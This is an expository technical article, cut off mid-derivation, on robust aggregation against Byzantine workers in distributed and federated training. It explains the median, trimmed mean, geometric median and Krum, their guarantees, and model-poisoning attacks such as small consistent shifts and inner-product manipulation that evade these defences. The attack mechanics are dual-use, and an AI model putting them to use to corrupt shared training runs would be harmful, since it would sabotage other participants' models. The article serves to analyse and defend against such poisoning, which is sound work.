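# Robust aggregation in distributed learning and attacks on the reference point of norm clipping

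## Training a model with some dishonest workers

Robust aggregation is the study of how to combine the work of many computers in distributed machine learning when some of them may be faulty or dishonest. A large model learns through a long series of small corrections, and developers often spread the computing of each correction over many machines. If a central machine averages whatever arrives, one bad contribution can spoil the result, so researchers have proposed replacements for the average. Several of these are versions of the median. Another, norm clipping, moves any contribution that is too far from a chosen reference point closer to it, then averages. Its safety depends partly on what an attacker who knows where that point is can do.

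### One round of training

A model is a list of numbers, called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the model performs on training data. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Computing the exact gradient requires going through all the data, which takes too much computation to do at every step, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random sample, called a batch.

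In the distributed version a server holds the model and n workers compute the estimates. One round has three steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker.
2. Each worker i draws a batch from its own data, computes a gradient estimate gᵢ and sends it back.
3. The server combines the n vectors with some rule F, the aggregator, and moves the parameters: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ·F(g₁, …, gₙ), where γ is the step size.

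Then the next round begins. In some systems, each worker takes many training steps on its own and sends the total change in its parameters instead of one gradient. The term "update" refers to either one.

The usual F is the plain average. Suppose a model has a single parameter and three honest workers send 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8, which average 1.0. An attacker who controls a fourth worker and wants the average to be −10 needs the four numbers to add up to −40, so the fourth worker sends −43. The server then steps ten times as far as it should, in the wrong direction. To make the average −1,000,000, the fourth worker would send −4,000,003.

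Weighting the workers differently does not help. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single bad worker can make any weighted sum with non-zero weights equal any value U. If the weights are λ₁, …, λₙ and the bad worker is the last, it sends U minus the others' weighted sum, all divided by λₙ, and the total is then U. Giving that worker a weight of zero would prevent this, but the server would have to know which worker to exclude. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) makes the same point about averaging whole models from users' devices, where one compromised device can control the average.

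### What the attackers know and want

Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything to the server. The term comes from work on fault tolerance in distributed computing and covers broken machines as well as malicious ones. Of the n workers, f are Byzantine, a fraction δ = f/n, and the rest are honest. Researchers in this field assume that the server is trustworthy but does not know which workers are Byzantine.

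The usual threat model assumes a powerful attacker. Blanchard and colleagues let the Byzantine workers collude, see the vectors that honest workers propose and know the aggregator. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, also assume that the attackers see the honest workers' computations, and that the set of Byzantine workers stays the same throughout training. They suggest registering participants in advance so that an attacker cannot return under new names. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, assume that the attacker has the training data and knows the step size but does not know the aggregator. Few real attackers would see every honest update, but the stronger assumption is useful because a defence that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who knows less.

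The Byzantine workers must be a minority. Suppose four workers send 0, 0, 1 and 1, and two of them are Byzantine. The workers in each pair agree exactly and either pair could be the honest one, so no single output is right in both cases. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition that an aggregator can keep its error within a fixed multiple of the honest vectors' scatter only if n > 2f.

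The attacks considered here are untargeted, meaning that the attacker wants the model to do badly on everything. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead leaves ordinary performance alone and plants a hidden response to a particular signal in the input. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem, and a defence that keeps training on course may not stop one, since a backdoored model can perform normally on every usual test. Özfatura and colleagues also distinguish attacks by their point of entry. An attacker can tamper with the training data or write the update directly. The second method, called model poisoning, lets the attacker choose any vector, as the threat model assumes.

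### Where untrusted machines train models

Training inside one data centre is the easier case. According to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), it assumes fast links, identical chips, and hardware that one operator owns and that fails only occasionally. The paper cites Meta's language model Llama 3 405B, whose training on 16,384 GPUs still stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty GPUs or memory. But the operator can restart from a saved copy, give every worker the same mixture of data, and repeat computations to catch mistakes.

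Federated learning removes most of that control. The data stay with the workers, which federated-learning papers call "clients" and which may be phones or hospitals. The server receives only their updates and cannot recompute them without the data. Honest updates also differ more because the participants' data differ. The variation caused by these data differences, called heterogeneity, does not average out over time as the noise from random batches does.

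Federated learning is already in commercial use, and Özfatura and colleagues give keyboard prediction and remote medical diagnosis as examples. Language models are a newer case. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that spread a run over several of their own sites from communities that train over the internet, and only the communities let strangers in. Avraham and colleagues report an open run in which 330 contributor nodes, mostly with consumer GPUs, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. A gatekeeper admitted each node after verifying its software package. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model with participants who needed no permission to join. Two earlier internet runs that they compare it with, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, had admitted only approved participants. Covenant's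 validator tested a sample of the submitted updates on small batches of data to see whether they lowered the loss, and chose which submissions to use. The system then rescaled the chosen updates relative to their median length, so that no oversized one could dominate, and averaged them. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, a hobby-scale project, is an untrained model of about 657 million parameters for volunteers to train together on their computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the computing used for frontier models. It counted trust among the added difficulties, but not as one likely to stop such runs from growing.

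The software check and the validator are both meant to keep bad contributions out before averaging. Neither of the two large open runs is described as using a median-type aggregator as its defence. The aggregators below are designed for cases where some bad contributions have got through.

### Four standard aggregators

Suppose five workers train a model with two parameters. Four are honest and send (3, 0), (1, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose average is (2.5, 0). The fifth is Byzantine and sends (−60, 0). The plain average of all five is (−10, 0), which points in the opposite direction to the honest average.

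**Coordinate-wise median.** The server takes each parameter separately and keeps the middle value:

[CM(g₁, …, gₙ)]ⱼ = median([g₁]ⱼ, …, [gₙ]ⱼ)

where [g]ⱼ is the j-th entry of g. The first entries in order are −60, 1, 3, 3, 3, with median 3. The second entries are −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, with median 0. The output is (3, 0). As long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, the middle value in each coordinate lies between two honest values, so no single entry can run away. Different entries may come from different workers, however, and the output need not be a vector that anyone sent.

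**Trimmed mean.** Again the server treats each parameter separately. It sorts the n values as s(1) ≤ … ≤ s(n), drops the f smallest and the f largest, and averages the rest:

[TM(g₁, …, gₙ)]ⱼ = (s(f+1) + … + s(n−f)) / (n − 2f)

With f = 1, the trimmed mean drops −60 and one of the 3s from the first coordinate and averages the remaining 1, 3 and 3 to get 2.33. In the second coordinate it drops −1 and 1, and the rest average 0. The output is (2.33, 0). It would have been the same if the Byzantine worker had sent (1, 0), an exact copy of an honest vector, so the attacker gained nothing by sending an extreme value. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed gradient descent with both the coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. The trimmed-mean version attains the best possible order of statistical error, while the median version has a slightly larger error bound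 but needs weaker assumptions.

**Geometric median.** The plain average is the point with the smallest total *squared* distance to the n vectors. The geometric median drops the squares:

GM(g₁, …, gₙ) = the v that minimises ‖v − g₁‖ + … + ‖v − gₙ‖

where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. Many papers call this aggregator RFA, for robust federated averaging. Dropping the squares changes how hard each vector pulls on the answer. In the average, a vector pulls in proportion to its distance. In the geometric median every vector pulls with the same unit force, however far away it is, and the answer lies where the forces balance.

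By symmetry, the balance point in the example is some (z, 0) with z between 1 and 3. The vectors (−60, 0) and (1, 0) each pull one unit to the left, and (3, 0) pulls one unit to the right. The other two, (3, 1) and (3, −1), must therefore each pull half a unit to the right. If u = 3 − z, the rightward part of each one's pull is u/√(u² + 1). Setting that equal to ½ gives u = 1/√3, about 0.58, so the output is about (2.42, 0). In general there is no closed-form solution. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) approximates the point with a smoothed form of Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average and gives less weight to vectors far from the current guess.

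**Krum.** The fourth rule, from Blanchard and colleagues, selects one of the vectors that the workers sent. Selecting the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others would withstand one attacker but not two. Suppose five honest workers send 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and two Byzantine workers send −70 and −10. The worker that sends −70 won't be selected, but it pulls the average of all seven numbers to −10. The number nearest the average always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server selects the other attacker's −10.

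Krum prevents this by ignoring distant vectors. Each vector's score counts only its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

score(i) = sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 vectors gⱼ nearest to gᵢ

The server picks the vector with the lowest score. The original analysis requires 2f + 2 < n. With the seven numbers, the rule uses three neighbours to compute each score. An honest 2 then scores 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and the partner's −10 scores 121 + 144 + 144 = 409, so the trick fails.

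In the five-vector example, Krum counts two neighbours for each vector. The vector (3, 0) lies at squared distance 1 from both (3, 1) and (3, −1), so it scores 2. Those two score 5 each, (1, 0) scores 9, and the outlier scores 7,690. Krum returns (3, 0) because it has the lowest score. Bareilles and colleagues use a version that counts one more neighbour, which also returns (3, 0) here. They also study MultiKrum, a variant that practitioners tend to prefer, which averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. With m = 4, it returns the honest average, (2.5, 0).

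| Aggregator | Output | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−10, 0) | 12.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (3, 0) | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | (2.33, 0) | 0.17 |
| Geometric median | (2.42, 0) | 0.08 |
| Krum, f = 1 | (3, 0) | 0.5 |

The ranking among the last four is specific to these vectors. The more general result is that moving the outlier from −60 to −6 million would change the plain average enormously and the other four not at all. Trimmed mean and Krum need a value for f, which the server has to guess, and Krum compares every pair of vectors, so its computation grows with the square of the number of workers.

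Rules based on whole-vector distance have a weakness that is hard to see in two dimensions. If a model has a million parameters and an honest update differs from the average by about 0.01 in each, the update's distance from the average is about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. A Byzantine worker can put an error of 10 in a single parameter, match the average in all the others, and be no farther away than an honest worker. Bulyan, a later aggregator, addresses this by selecting vectors as Krum does and then applying a trimmed mean to the selection.

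Every aggregation rule leaves some error in the worst case. Suppose five workers, one of them Byzantine, send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the 1 is false, the honest workers agree completely and a sound aggregator has to return 0. If one of the zeros is false, the server receives the same five numbers and still returns 0, but the honest average is 0.25. The squared error is then 0.0625, one third of the honest values' mean squared distance from their average (0.1875). Bareilles and colleagues prove that for every aggregator this ratio reaches at least f/(n − 2f) in the worst case, where f of the n workers are Byzantine. The bound is 1/3 with one Byzantine worker in five and 2 with two in five. Because it is a multiple of the honest workers' disagreement, an attacker can do more damage without standing out when the honest updates differ more.

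## What the guarantees assume about honest updates

Every guarantee for a robust aggregator limits its error to some multiple of the disagreement among honest workers. The two main definitions of robustness measure this disagreement differently and allow different amounts of error when there are few or no attackers.

### Two definitions of robustness

Karimireddy and colleagues treat the n updates as random vectors x₁, …, xₙ, of which a share δ may be Byzantine. The honest ones are independent of each other, and for any two honest workers i and j

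E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ρ²

where E means the average over the random choice of batches. The bound ρ² is the honest spread. If x̄ is the average of the honest updates, an aggregator F is (δₘₐₓ, c)-robust when, for every Byzantine share δ up to δₘₐₓ,

E‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ cδρ²

The constant c measures the quality of the output. The other constant, δₘₐₓ, is the breakdown point, which is the largest Byzantine share the guarantee covers. It cannot exceed one half. The right-hand side is zero when there are no Byzantine workers or when ρ = 0, so in both cases the aggregator has to return the exact average of the honest updates. When ρ = 0, those updates are identical and easy to pick out. Classical robust statistics concentrated on the breakdown point and required only that the output stay finite, while this definition also limits the output's error.

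Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a definition without probabilities. An aggregator is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and every set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² over the vectors in S)

where x̄_S is the average of S. The right-hand side is κ times the variance of S. Since the server does not know which n − f workers are honest, the inequality has to hold for every possible choice. It also has to hold in every round. An aggregator that does well on average but occasionally fails badly can meet the first definition and not the second. The two scales are easy to compare: when honest updates are independent and come from the same distribution, the expected squared distance between two of them is twice their variance.

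The definitions part company when δ is small. The first bound shrinks to zero with the Byzantine share, but κ can be any constant. Allouah and colleagues show that a κ of order f/n is enough to imply the first definition. The lowest possible κ, as the previous section noted, is f/(n − 2f). Writing r for that ratio, the formulas that Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) list in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* are 4(1 + r)² for both medians, 6(1 + r) for Krum and 6r(1 + r) for the trimmed mean. They give these values:

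| Aggregator | κ with no Byzantine workers | κ with 20% | κ with 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 4 | 7.1 | 36 |
| Geometric median | 4 | 7.1 | 36 |
| Krum | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 2.7 | 36 |
| Lowest possible | 0 | 0.33 | 2 |

These are proven upper limits, and the actual errors may be much smaller. Only the trimmed mean has a limit that falls to zero when there are no attackers.

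### Why some error always remains

In the earlier example, five workers sent 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the server could not determine whether the 1 was false. Karimireddy and colleagues use the same idea in a proof for random updates, based on two situations that the server cannot distinguish.

In the first situation, every worker is honest and sends ρ/√δ with probability δ/2 and 0 otherwise. Two workers send different values with probability just under δ, and their squared difference is then ρ²/δ, so the honest spread is just under ρ². The true mean is (δ/2) × (ρ/√δ) = ρ√δ/2.

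In the second situation every honest worker sends 0, so the honest mean is 0. The Byzantine workers sample the number of non-zero values that the first situation would have produced, and send that many copies of ρ/√δ. On average they need δn/2 copies, and they control δn workers, so by Markov's inequality they have enough workers at least half the time.

When they do, the server receives the same numbers in both situations, but the correct answers are ρ√δ/2 apart. Whatever it returns is therefore at least half that distance from one of them. The squared gap between the answers is δρ²/4. The published theorem gives the bound as δρ², with a larger constant than the proof supports, but the dependence on δ and ρ² is sound.

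Suppose ρ = 1 and δ = 0.04, with 100 workers. In the first situation, about two workers send 5 and the rest send 0, so the mean is 0.1. Four Byzantine workers can usually fake those fives. With a million workers, there would be about 20,000 fives and up to 40,000 Byzantine workers to fake them, so adding workers doesn't help if the Byzantine share stays the same. For a given share, a defender can lower this floor only by reducing the honest spread.

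### Honest updates that median-type rules misread

Worse, some aggregators return the wrong answer even when nobody is attacking. Suppose an odd number of honest workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The mean is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1, and so is Krum's output, because Krum returns one of the values sent. The squared error is about 1 however many workers take part. The first definition allows no error when δ = 0, so both rules fail it. They pass the second because the variance of the updates is also about 1 and their κ is large enough to cover the error.

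Noise with a single peak can also cause this. Karimireddy and colleagues consider updates with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, where most values are a little above 1 and a few are very large. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75, but half of the values lie below the cube root of 2, about 1.26. The median settles near 1.26 however many honest workers there are. Subtracting 1.5 from every update gives gradients with mean zero, as at a point where the average loss is at its minimum. The median gradient there is about −0.24, so the server moves the model away from the minimum until the median gradient is zero.

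The third case is an experiment with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images in ten classes. Karimireddy and colleagues made each class half as common as the one before it, so about half of the images belonged to the first class and a quarter to the second. They divided the images among 16 workers, all honest, and each worker computed its gradient from a single image. Gradients from the same class are much more alike than gradients from different classes, so the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum followed the two common classes and treated the other eight as outliers. Accuracy stopped rising near 75%, the two common classes' share of the test images.

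The trimmed mean did not hit this ceiling, but that is weaker evidence in its favour than it seems. The default in these experiments was to trim in proportion to the share of Byzantine workers, so with no Byzantine workers the trimmed mean was the plain average. A server that expected attackers and trimmed accordingly would also discard some of the rare classes.

One image per worker is an extreme setting. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that median-type rules may be good enough for ordinary image recognition with large batches, where the noise is close to a normal distribution. They expect these rules to have trouble with small batches, imbalanced data and language tasks, where the gradients often include a few large outliers.

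### A small shift inside the noise

An attacker can hide malicious changes in the noise even when it is exactly normally distributed. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) argues that earlier attacks and defences all assumed that an attacker must make large changes. The paper's attack instead moves every parameter by a small number of standard deviations in a consistent direction.

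Suppose the honest values of a single parameter follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The server takes the median of the values from 25 workers, 5 of which are Byzantine. The attacker wants its own value to be the median and to be as far from μ as possible.

1. The median of 25 values is the 13th in order. With 5 workers of its own, the attacker needs 8 honest values that lie farther out on the same side.
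2. There are 20 honest workers, so those 8 are 40% of them.
3. In a normal distribution, 40% of values lie above μ + zσ when z is about 0.25.
4. All 5 Byzantine workers send μ + 0.25σ. On average 8 honest values lie above theirs and 12 below, which puts the Byzantine value in 13th place.

In general, z is the point below which a share (n − f − s)/(n − f) of the normal distribution lies, where s is the number of honest values that the attacker needs, n/2 + 1 rounded down, minus f. Karimireddy and colleagues use this formula. The first version of *A Little Is Enough* uses n in place of n − f throughout and gets z = 0.47 for the same case, but that would leave only about 6 honest values beyond the Byzantine ones, which is too few. z increases with the number of attackers, reaching about 1.06 with 11 Byzantine workers among 25.

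If all workers draw on the same kind of data, the attacker can do this without seeing the honest updates, because it can estimate μ and σ from its own workers' gradients.

Suppose the model has d parameters with equal and independent noise, and the median moves by 0.25σ in each one. The squared error is about 0.064dσ². The honest spread is 2dσ², so the error is about 0.032ρ². An aggregator that made this error in every round would still satisfy the first definition with any c above 0.16. The attack therefore stays within the guarantee, but its effect over thousands of rounds is a separate question.

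### Why distance does not expose the attacker

The attack works even better against Krum, which compares whole vectors, because an honest update's distance from the mean grows as √d. In the earlier example of a million parameters with σ = 0.01, that distance was about 10, so two honest updates are about 14.1 apart. A Byzantine update with z = 0.25 is only 2.5 from the mean and about 10.3 from each honest update, so Krum scores it as better than any honest one. The same is true for any z below 1.

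The useful part of the update need not grow in the same way. If the true gradient in this example has length 1, the attacker's 2.5 is more than enough to overwhelm it. According to the abstract of the published version of *A Little Is Enough*, the attack depends on the variance between workers being high enough.

Baruch and colleagues first measured the harm a hidden shift could do if every worker made it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a shift of half a standard deviation cut a small network's best accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%. On MNIST, the same shift cut it only from 96.1% to 89.0%. They attribute the larger drop to CIFAR-10 being the harder task, on which honest workers disagree more.

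They then let 20% of the workers shift CIFAR-10 parameters by one standard deviation. Relative to training without an attack, accuracy fell by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan and 45% with a trimmed mean. The plain average did best, with a fall of 28%, because the honest workers diluted the shift to a fifth of its size. Averaging is still no defence against a single huge update. The shift was more than three times what the counting argument gives for this share of attackers, so these results show the damage that small shifts can do but don't test the formula for z.

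### Reversing the direction of the step

Both definitions limit how far the aggregate can be from the honest average. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, point out that gradient descent also needs the aggregate to point in roughly the right direction. For a small step to lower the loss, the inner product of the true gradient g and the aggregate F has to be positive. If a guarantee only promises that F is within r of g, then

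⟨g, F⟩ ≥ ‖g‖² − r‖g‖ = ‖g‖(‖g‖ − r)

The right-hand side is positive only when the gradient is longer than r. Near a minimum the gradient approaches zero while the noise between workers remains, so at some point the guarantee no longer rules out a step that raises the loss.

Inner-product manipulation, an attack by Xie and colleagues, exploits this. The Byzantine workers send −εḡ, where ḡ is the honest average and ε is a positive number. Against a plain average, a small ε only shortens the step. With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, the average is (0.8 − 0.2ε)ḡ, which reverses direction only when ε exceeds 4.

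In the earlier example, each honest update is about 10 from the mean and the gradient ḡ has length 1. If 11 of 25 workers are Byzantine and send −0.1ḡ, which is only 1.1 from the mean, however, Krum selects that vector and the server takes a short step in the wrong direction. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, which is the sum of the squared distances to its 12 nearest neighbours. A Byzantine update has 10 identical copies at distance zero and two honest neighbours at a squared distance of about 101 each, so it scores about 202. An honest update's nearest neighbours are the 11 Byzantine updates, also at about 101 each, and one honest update at about 200, so it scores roughly 1,300.

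Xie and colleagues prove a version of this under more restrictive conditions. The honest updates must lie within ‖ḡ‖ of their mean, and there must be more than 884 of them when ε = 0.1. The example above satisfies neither condition, so Krum is more vulnerable in high dimensions than the theorem shows.

Attacking the median requires the opposite tactic. Suppose that the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Any two false values below −0.1 would give the same result. When there is one fewer attacker than honest workers, the attackers can always make the smallest honest value the median. The inequality behind Xie and colleagues' proof implies that this must reverse the sign whenever the honest mean is smaller than the standard deviation of the honest values divided by √(h − 1), where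 h is the number of honest workers. With 13 honest workers and 12 Byzantine ones, the threshold is 0.29 standard deviations.

As Xie and colleagues say, none of this contradicts the earlier proofs of bounded error. They propose a new definition that requires the expected aggregate to have a non-negative inner product with the true gradient. This condition is too weak on its own, because an aggregator that always returned zero would satisfy it and the model would never learn.

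*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both inner-product manipulation and "A Little Is Enough" as ḡ + ζa, where a is the direction of the attack and ζ its strength. For "A Little Is Enough", a is minus the vector of standard deviations. For inner-product manipulation, a is −ḡ, so a ζ of 1.1 produces −0.1ḡ. Both attacks work because the noise in honest updates is large compared with the gradient. Larger batches reduce that noise, and so does worker momentum, in which each worker sends a running average of its gradients. But neither removes the differences between updates caused by workers having different data.

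### When honest workers have different data

Suppose now that each worker computes the exact gradient on all its data, so that heterogeneity is the only reason for honest gradients to differ. The simplest assumption about it is that, at every setting of the model, the average squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average is at most a constant G². Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust aggregator then reaches a model at which the squared length of the honest gradient is at most

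4κG² + (a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T)

after T rounds. If all the workers have the same data, G is zero and the error disappears with enough training. Otherwise the first term stays. They also restate a result from a 2022 paper by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, that no algorithm can guarantee an error of lower order than (f/n)G².

The example of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 also shows why more training cannot help. Let these be the preferred values aᵢ of five workers who are fitting a single number x, where worker i has the loss ½(x − aᵢ)². As before, the right answer is 0 if the 1 is false and 0.25 if one of the zeros is false. The workers send the same gradients in both cases in every round. The choice with the smallest worst-case error is x = 0.125, which leaves a gradient of size 0.125 in both cases, or 0.0156 when squared.

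A fixed G is often unrealistic. Suppose that worker i's loss is ½hᵢ(x − a)², so that all workers agree on the best x but their losses curve by different amounts hᵢ. Their gradients are hᵢ(x − a), and the differences between them grow without limit as x moves away from a. No constant G² covers every x. A broader condition, called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, allows for this by letting the differences grow with the gradient:

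average of ‖∇Lᵢ − ∇L_H‖² over the honest workers ≤ G² + B²‖∇L_H‖²

where ∇Lᵢ is worker i's gradient and ∇L_H is the honest average. Realism has a price here. According to Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, who extend a theorem from a 2023 paper on tight error bounds, an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error under this condition only if

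f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and the squared gradient that it guarantees cannot then be below

¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

When B = 0, the first condition is the usual requirement that fewer than half of the workers be Byzantine, and the second gives exactly 0.0156 for the five workers above. The breakdown point falls to a third when B² = 1 and to a tenth when B² = 8.

An honest majority may not be sufficient, as an example with three workers shows. One honest worker's data have no bearing on x, so its gradient is always 0. The other honest worker sends 2(x − a). Their average is x − a, and each differs from it by |x − a|, so G = 0 and B² = 1. The Byzantine worker sends 2(x − b), for some b of its choosing. The server cannot determine from these gradients whether the honest minimum is at a or b, and the attacker can place b arbitrarily far from a. One Byzantine worker in three is exactly the breakdown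 point for B² = 1.

The floor also rises steeply before the breakdown point. With 5 Byzantine workers among 25, it is G²/12 when B = 0 and G²/4 when B² = 2, and the guarantee no longer holds when B² = 3.

The guarantees for actual aggregators allow less heterogeneity than this. The convergence result that Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues use requires κB² < 1, which matches the breakdown point exactly when κ is as low as possible. But the table above gives Krum a κ of 8 when 20% of the workers are Byzantine, so B² must be below 1/8, whereas the theoretical limit at that share is 3. Since 8 is an upper bound on κ, Krum may tolerate more heterogeneity than that, but there is no proof that it does.

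One way to close the gap is to mix the updates before aggregating them. *Fixing by Mixing* introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. The server then applies Krum or a median to the results. This reduces κ to order f/n for all four standard aggregators, as long as the Byzantine share is bounded away from one half. Bucketing, which averages random groups of updates, has a similar aim. Mixing helps most clearly when attackers are few. Wang and colleagues cite a condition for a provable improvement, δ < κ/(8 + 9κ), that cannot hold once a ninth of the workers are Byzantine.

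### Assumptions in papers from 2026

Wang and colleagues (July 2026) use the (f, κ) definition and allow the workers' data to differ. They assume that every honest gradient is within G of the honest mean, which is stricter than limiting the average squared distance from that mean. If 99 honest workers send 0 and one sends 10, the average squared distance is about 1, but the largest is about 98. In a federation of hospitals, one hospital with unusual patients would determine G for all of them.

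Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, keep the cδρ² definition. They study servers that apply each update as soon as it arrives. They assume that all workers sample from the same data, that the noise has variance at most σ², and that no honest gradient is longer than a fixed G. Karimireddy and colleagues had objected to an earlier defence's assumption of an absolute limit on the noise, because it excludes even normally distributed noise. The limit on gradient length excludes it too, along with the skewed distribution that defeats the median. Even under these favourable conditions, when the server waits for every worker before each step, an error of order cδσ² remains unless the workers reduce their variance, with momentum or otherwise.

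## Errors that add up over rounds

A guarantee for an aggregator limits its error in one round, but training takes thousands of rounds, and errors in the same direction add up. Suppose the loss is nearly flat in some parameter, the step size is 0.1, and an attacker shifts the aggregate by 0.01 in the same direction every round. After 10,000 rounds, the attack has moved the parameter by 10. If each error had a random sign, most would cancel and the parameter would typically move by about 0.1.

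If the loss is curved, the drift eventually stops. For example, the loss ½μx² has its minimum at 0 and gradient μx. If the aggregate is always μx − e, the server keeps moving x until the aggregate is zero, at x = e/μ, where the loss is e²/(2μ) above its minimum. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, put the bias that Byzantine workers can add in each round at order σ√δ, where σ² is the variance of an honest gradient. With e of that size, the excess loss is of order δσ²/μ, and more training does not reduce it.

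An attack that works in this way is time-coupled. "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation are both of this kind.

### How much of the damage comes from repetition

The standard deviations that "A Little Is Enough" uses to set its shift change slowly during training, so the shift points in nearly the same direction each round. Özfatura and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, with the same kind of data at every worker, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Over 6,250 rounds, the average similarity between one round's shift and the next was 0.94. When the workers used momentum, it rose to 0.995 with β = 0.9 and 0.999 with β = 0.99. Some of this alignment is automatic because standard deviations are never negative. Even two unrelated vectors with many entries spread evenly between 0 and 1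 have a similarity of about 0.75.

Özfatura and colleagues then reversed the sign of the shift in every round. They tested this on the trimmed mean, which is vulnerable to the ordinary attack, and training converged normally. They report this comparison for only one aggregator, but it isolates the effect of repetition well because the shift in any single round is the same size in both versions.

### Why it matters who sent what

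Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a large class of defences cannot remove the accumulated error. Their theorem covers every permutation-invariant method, meaning one that would give the same result if someone shuffled the updates among the workers in each round. The two medians, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all qualify because they ignore which worker sent which vector. For any such method, there is a training problem on which the model x̃ₜ after t rounds has

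E[L(x̃ₜ)] − L(x*) ≥ (a constant) × δσ²/μ

where L is the loss and x* its minimum. As before, σ² bounds the variance of an honest gradient around the true one. The other symbol, μ, measures how strongly the loss curves: L rises by at least ½μ times the squared distance from x*. A flatter loss has a smaller μ and a larger guaranteed error.

The proof constructs two problems with a single parameter x that the server cannot distinguish. Let q = δ/6.

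1. In the all-honest problem, the loss is ½μx² − σ√q·x, with its minimum at x = σ√q/μ. Each worker's gradient is μx − σ/√q with probability q and μx otherwise. The average is μx − σ√q, which is the true gradient, and the variance is just under σ².
2. In the attacked problem, the loss is ½μx², with its minimum at 0. Honest workers always send μx. The Byzantine workers draw at random the number of outliers that the all-honest problem would have produced, and that many of them send μx − σ/√q.
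3. The attackers need δn/6 outliers on average and have δn workers. By a Chernoff bound, which limits the chance that a random count far exceeds its average, they have enough workers in all t rounds with probability at least one half, provided that δn ≥ 4(1 + log t).
4. When they do, the server receives the same set of numbers in every round of both problems, so a permutation-invariant method returns the same x. The two minima are σ√q/μ apart, and x is at least half that distance from one of them. The excess loss there is at least σ²q/(8μ), or δσ²/(48μ).

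The condition in step 3 requires 41 Byzantine workers for 10,000 rounds and 60 for a million. Typical experiments with 25 workers are too small to meet it, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but similar failures still occur. Karimireddy and colleagues found that the "A Little Is Enough" attack significantly reduced the accuracy of every aggregator they tried on CIFAR-10, and their conference slides report losses of 20–60% on MNIST.

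A server that kept records for each worker could tell the two problems apart. Suppose 60 of 300 workers are Byzantine, so q = 1/30. Over 300 rounds of the all-honest problem, each worker sends about 10 outliers. In the attacked problem, the 240 honest workers send none, and the 60 Byzantine workers send about 50 each if they take turns.

A server can use memory of past rounds and still be permutation-invariant, for example if it averages its past aggregates or clips updates around the previous aggregate. The theorem applies to such a server as long as nothing links a worker's update in one round to the same worker's update in the next.

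The records help only if the same workers stay Byzantine. If the attackers could take over a different set of workers each round, they could spread the outliers evenly over all 300, and the records would look the same in both problems. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the lower bound then applies to every algorithm.

### Momentum at the workers

The simplest way to connect a worker's updates is to let the worker do it. With worker momentum, each honest worker i keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead of the latest gradient:

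mᵢ,ₜ = (1 − β)gᵢ,ₜ + βmᵢ,ₜ₋₁

Here gᵢ,ₜ is the worker's gradient in round t, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the past. The server applies a robust aggregator to the running averages and moves the model: xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − γF(m₁,ₜ, …, mₙ,ₜ). The method is not permutation-invariant, because swapping two workers' gradients in one round would change both their averages. The server doesn't need to keep any records.

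Substituting the rule into itself repeatedly shows what the average contains:

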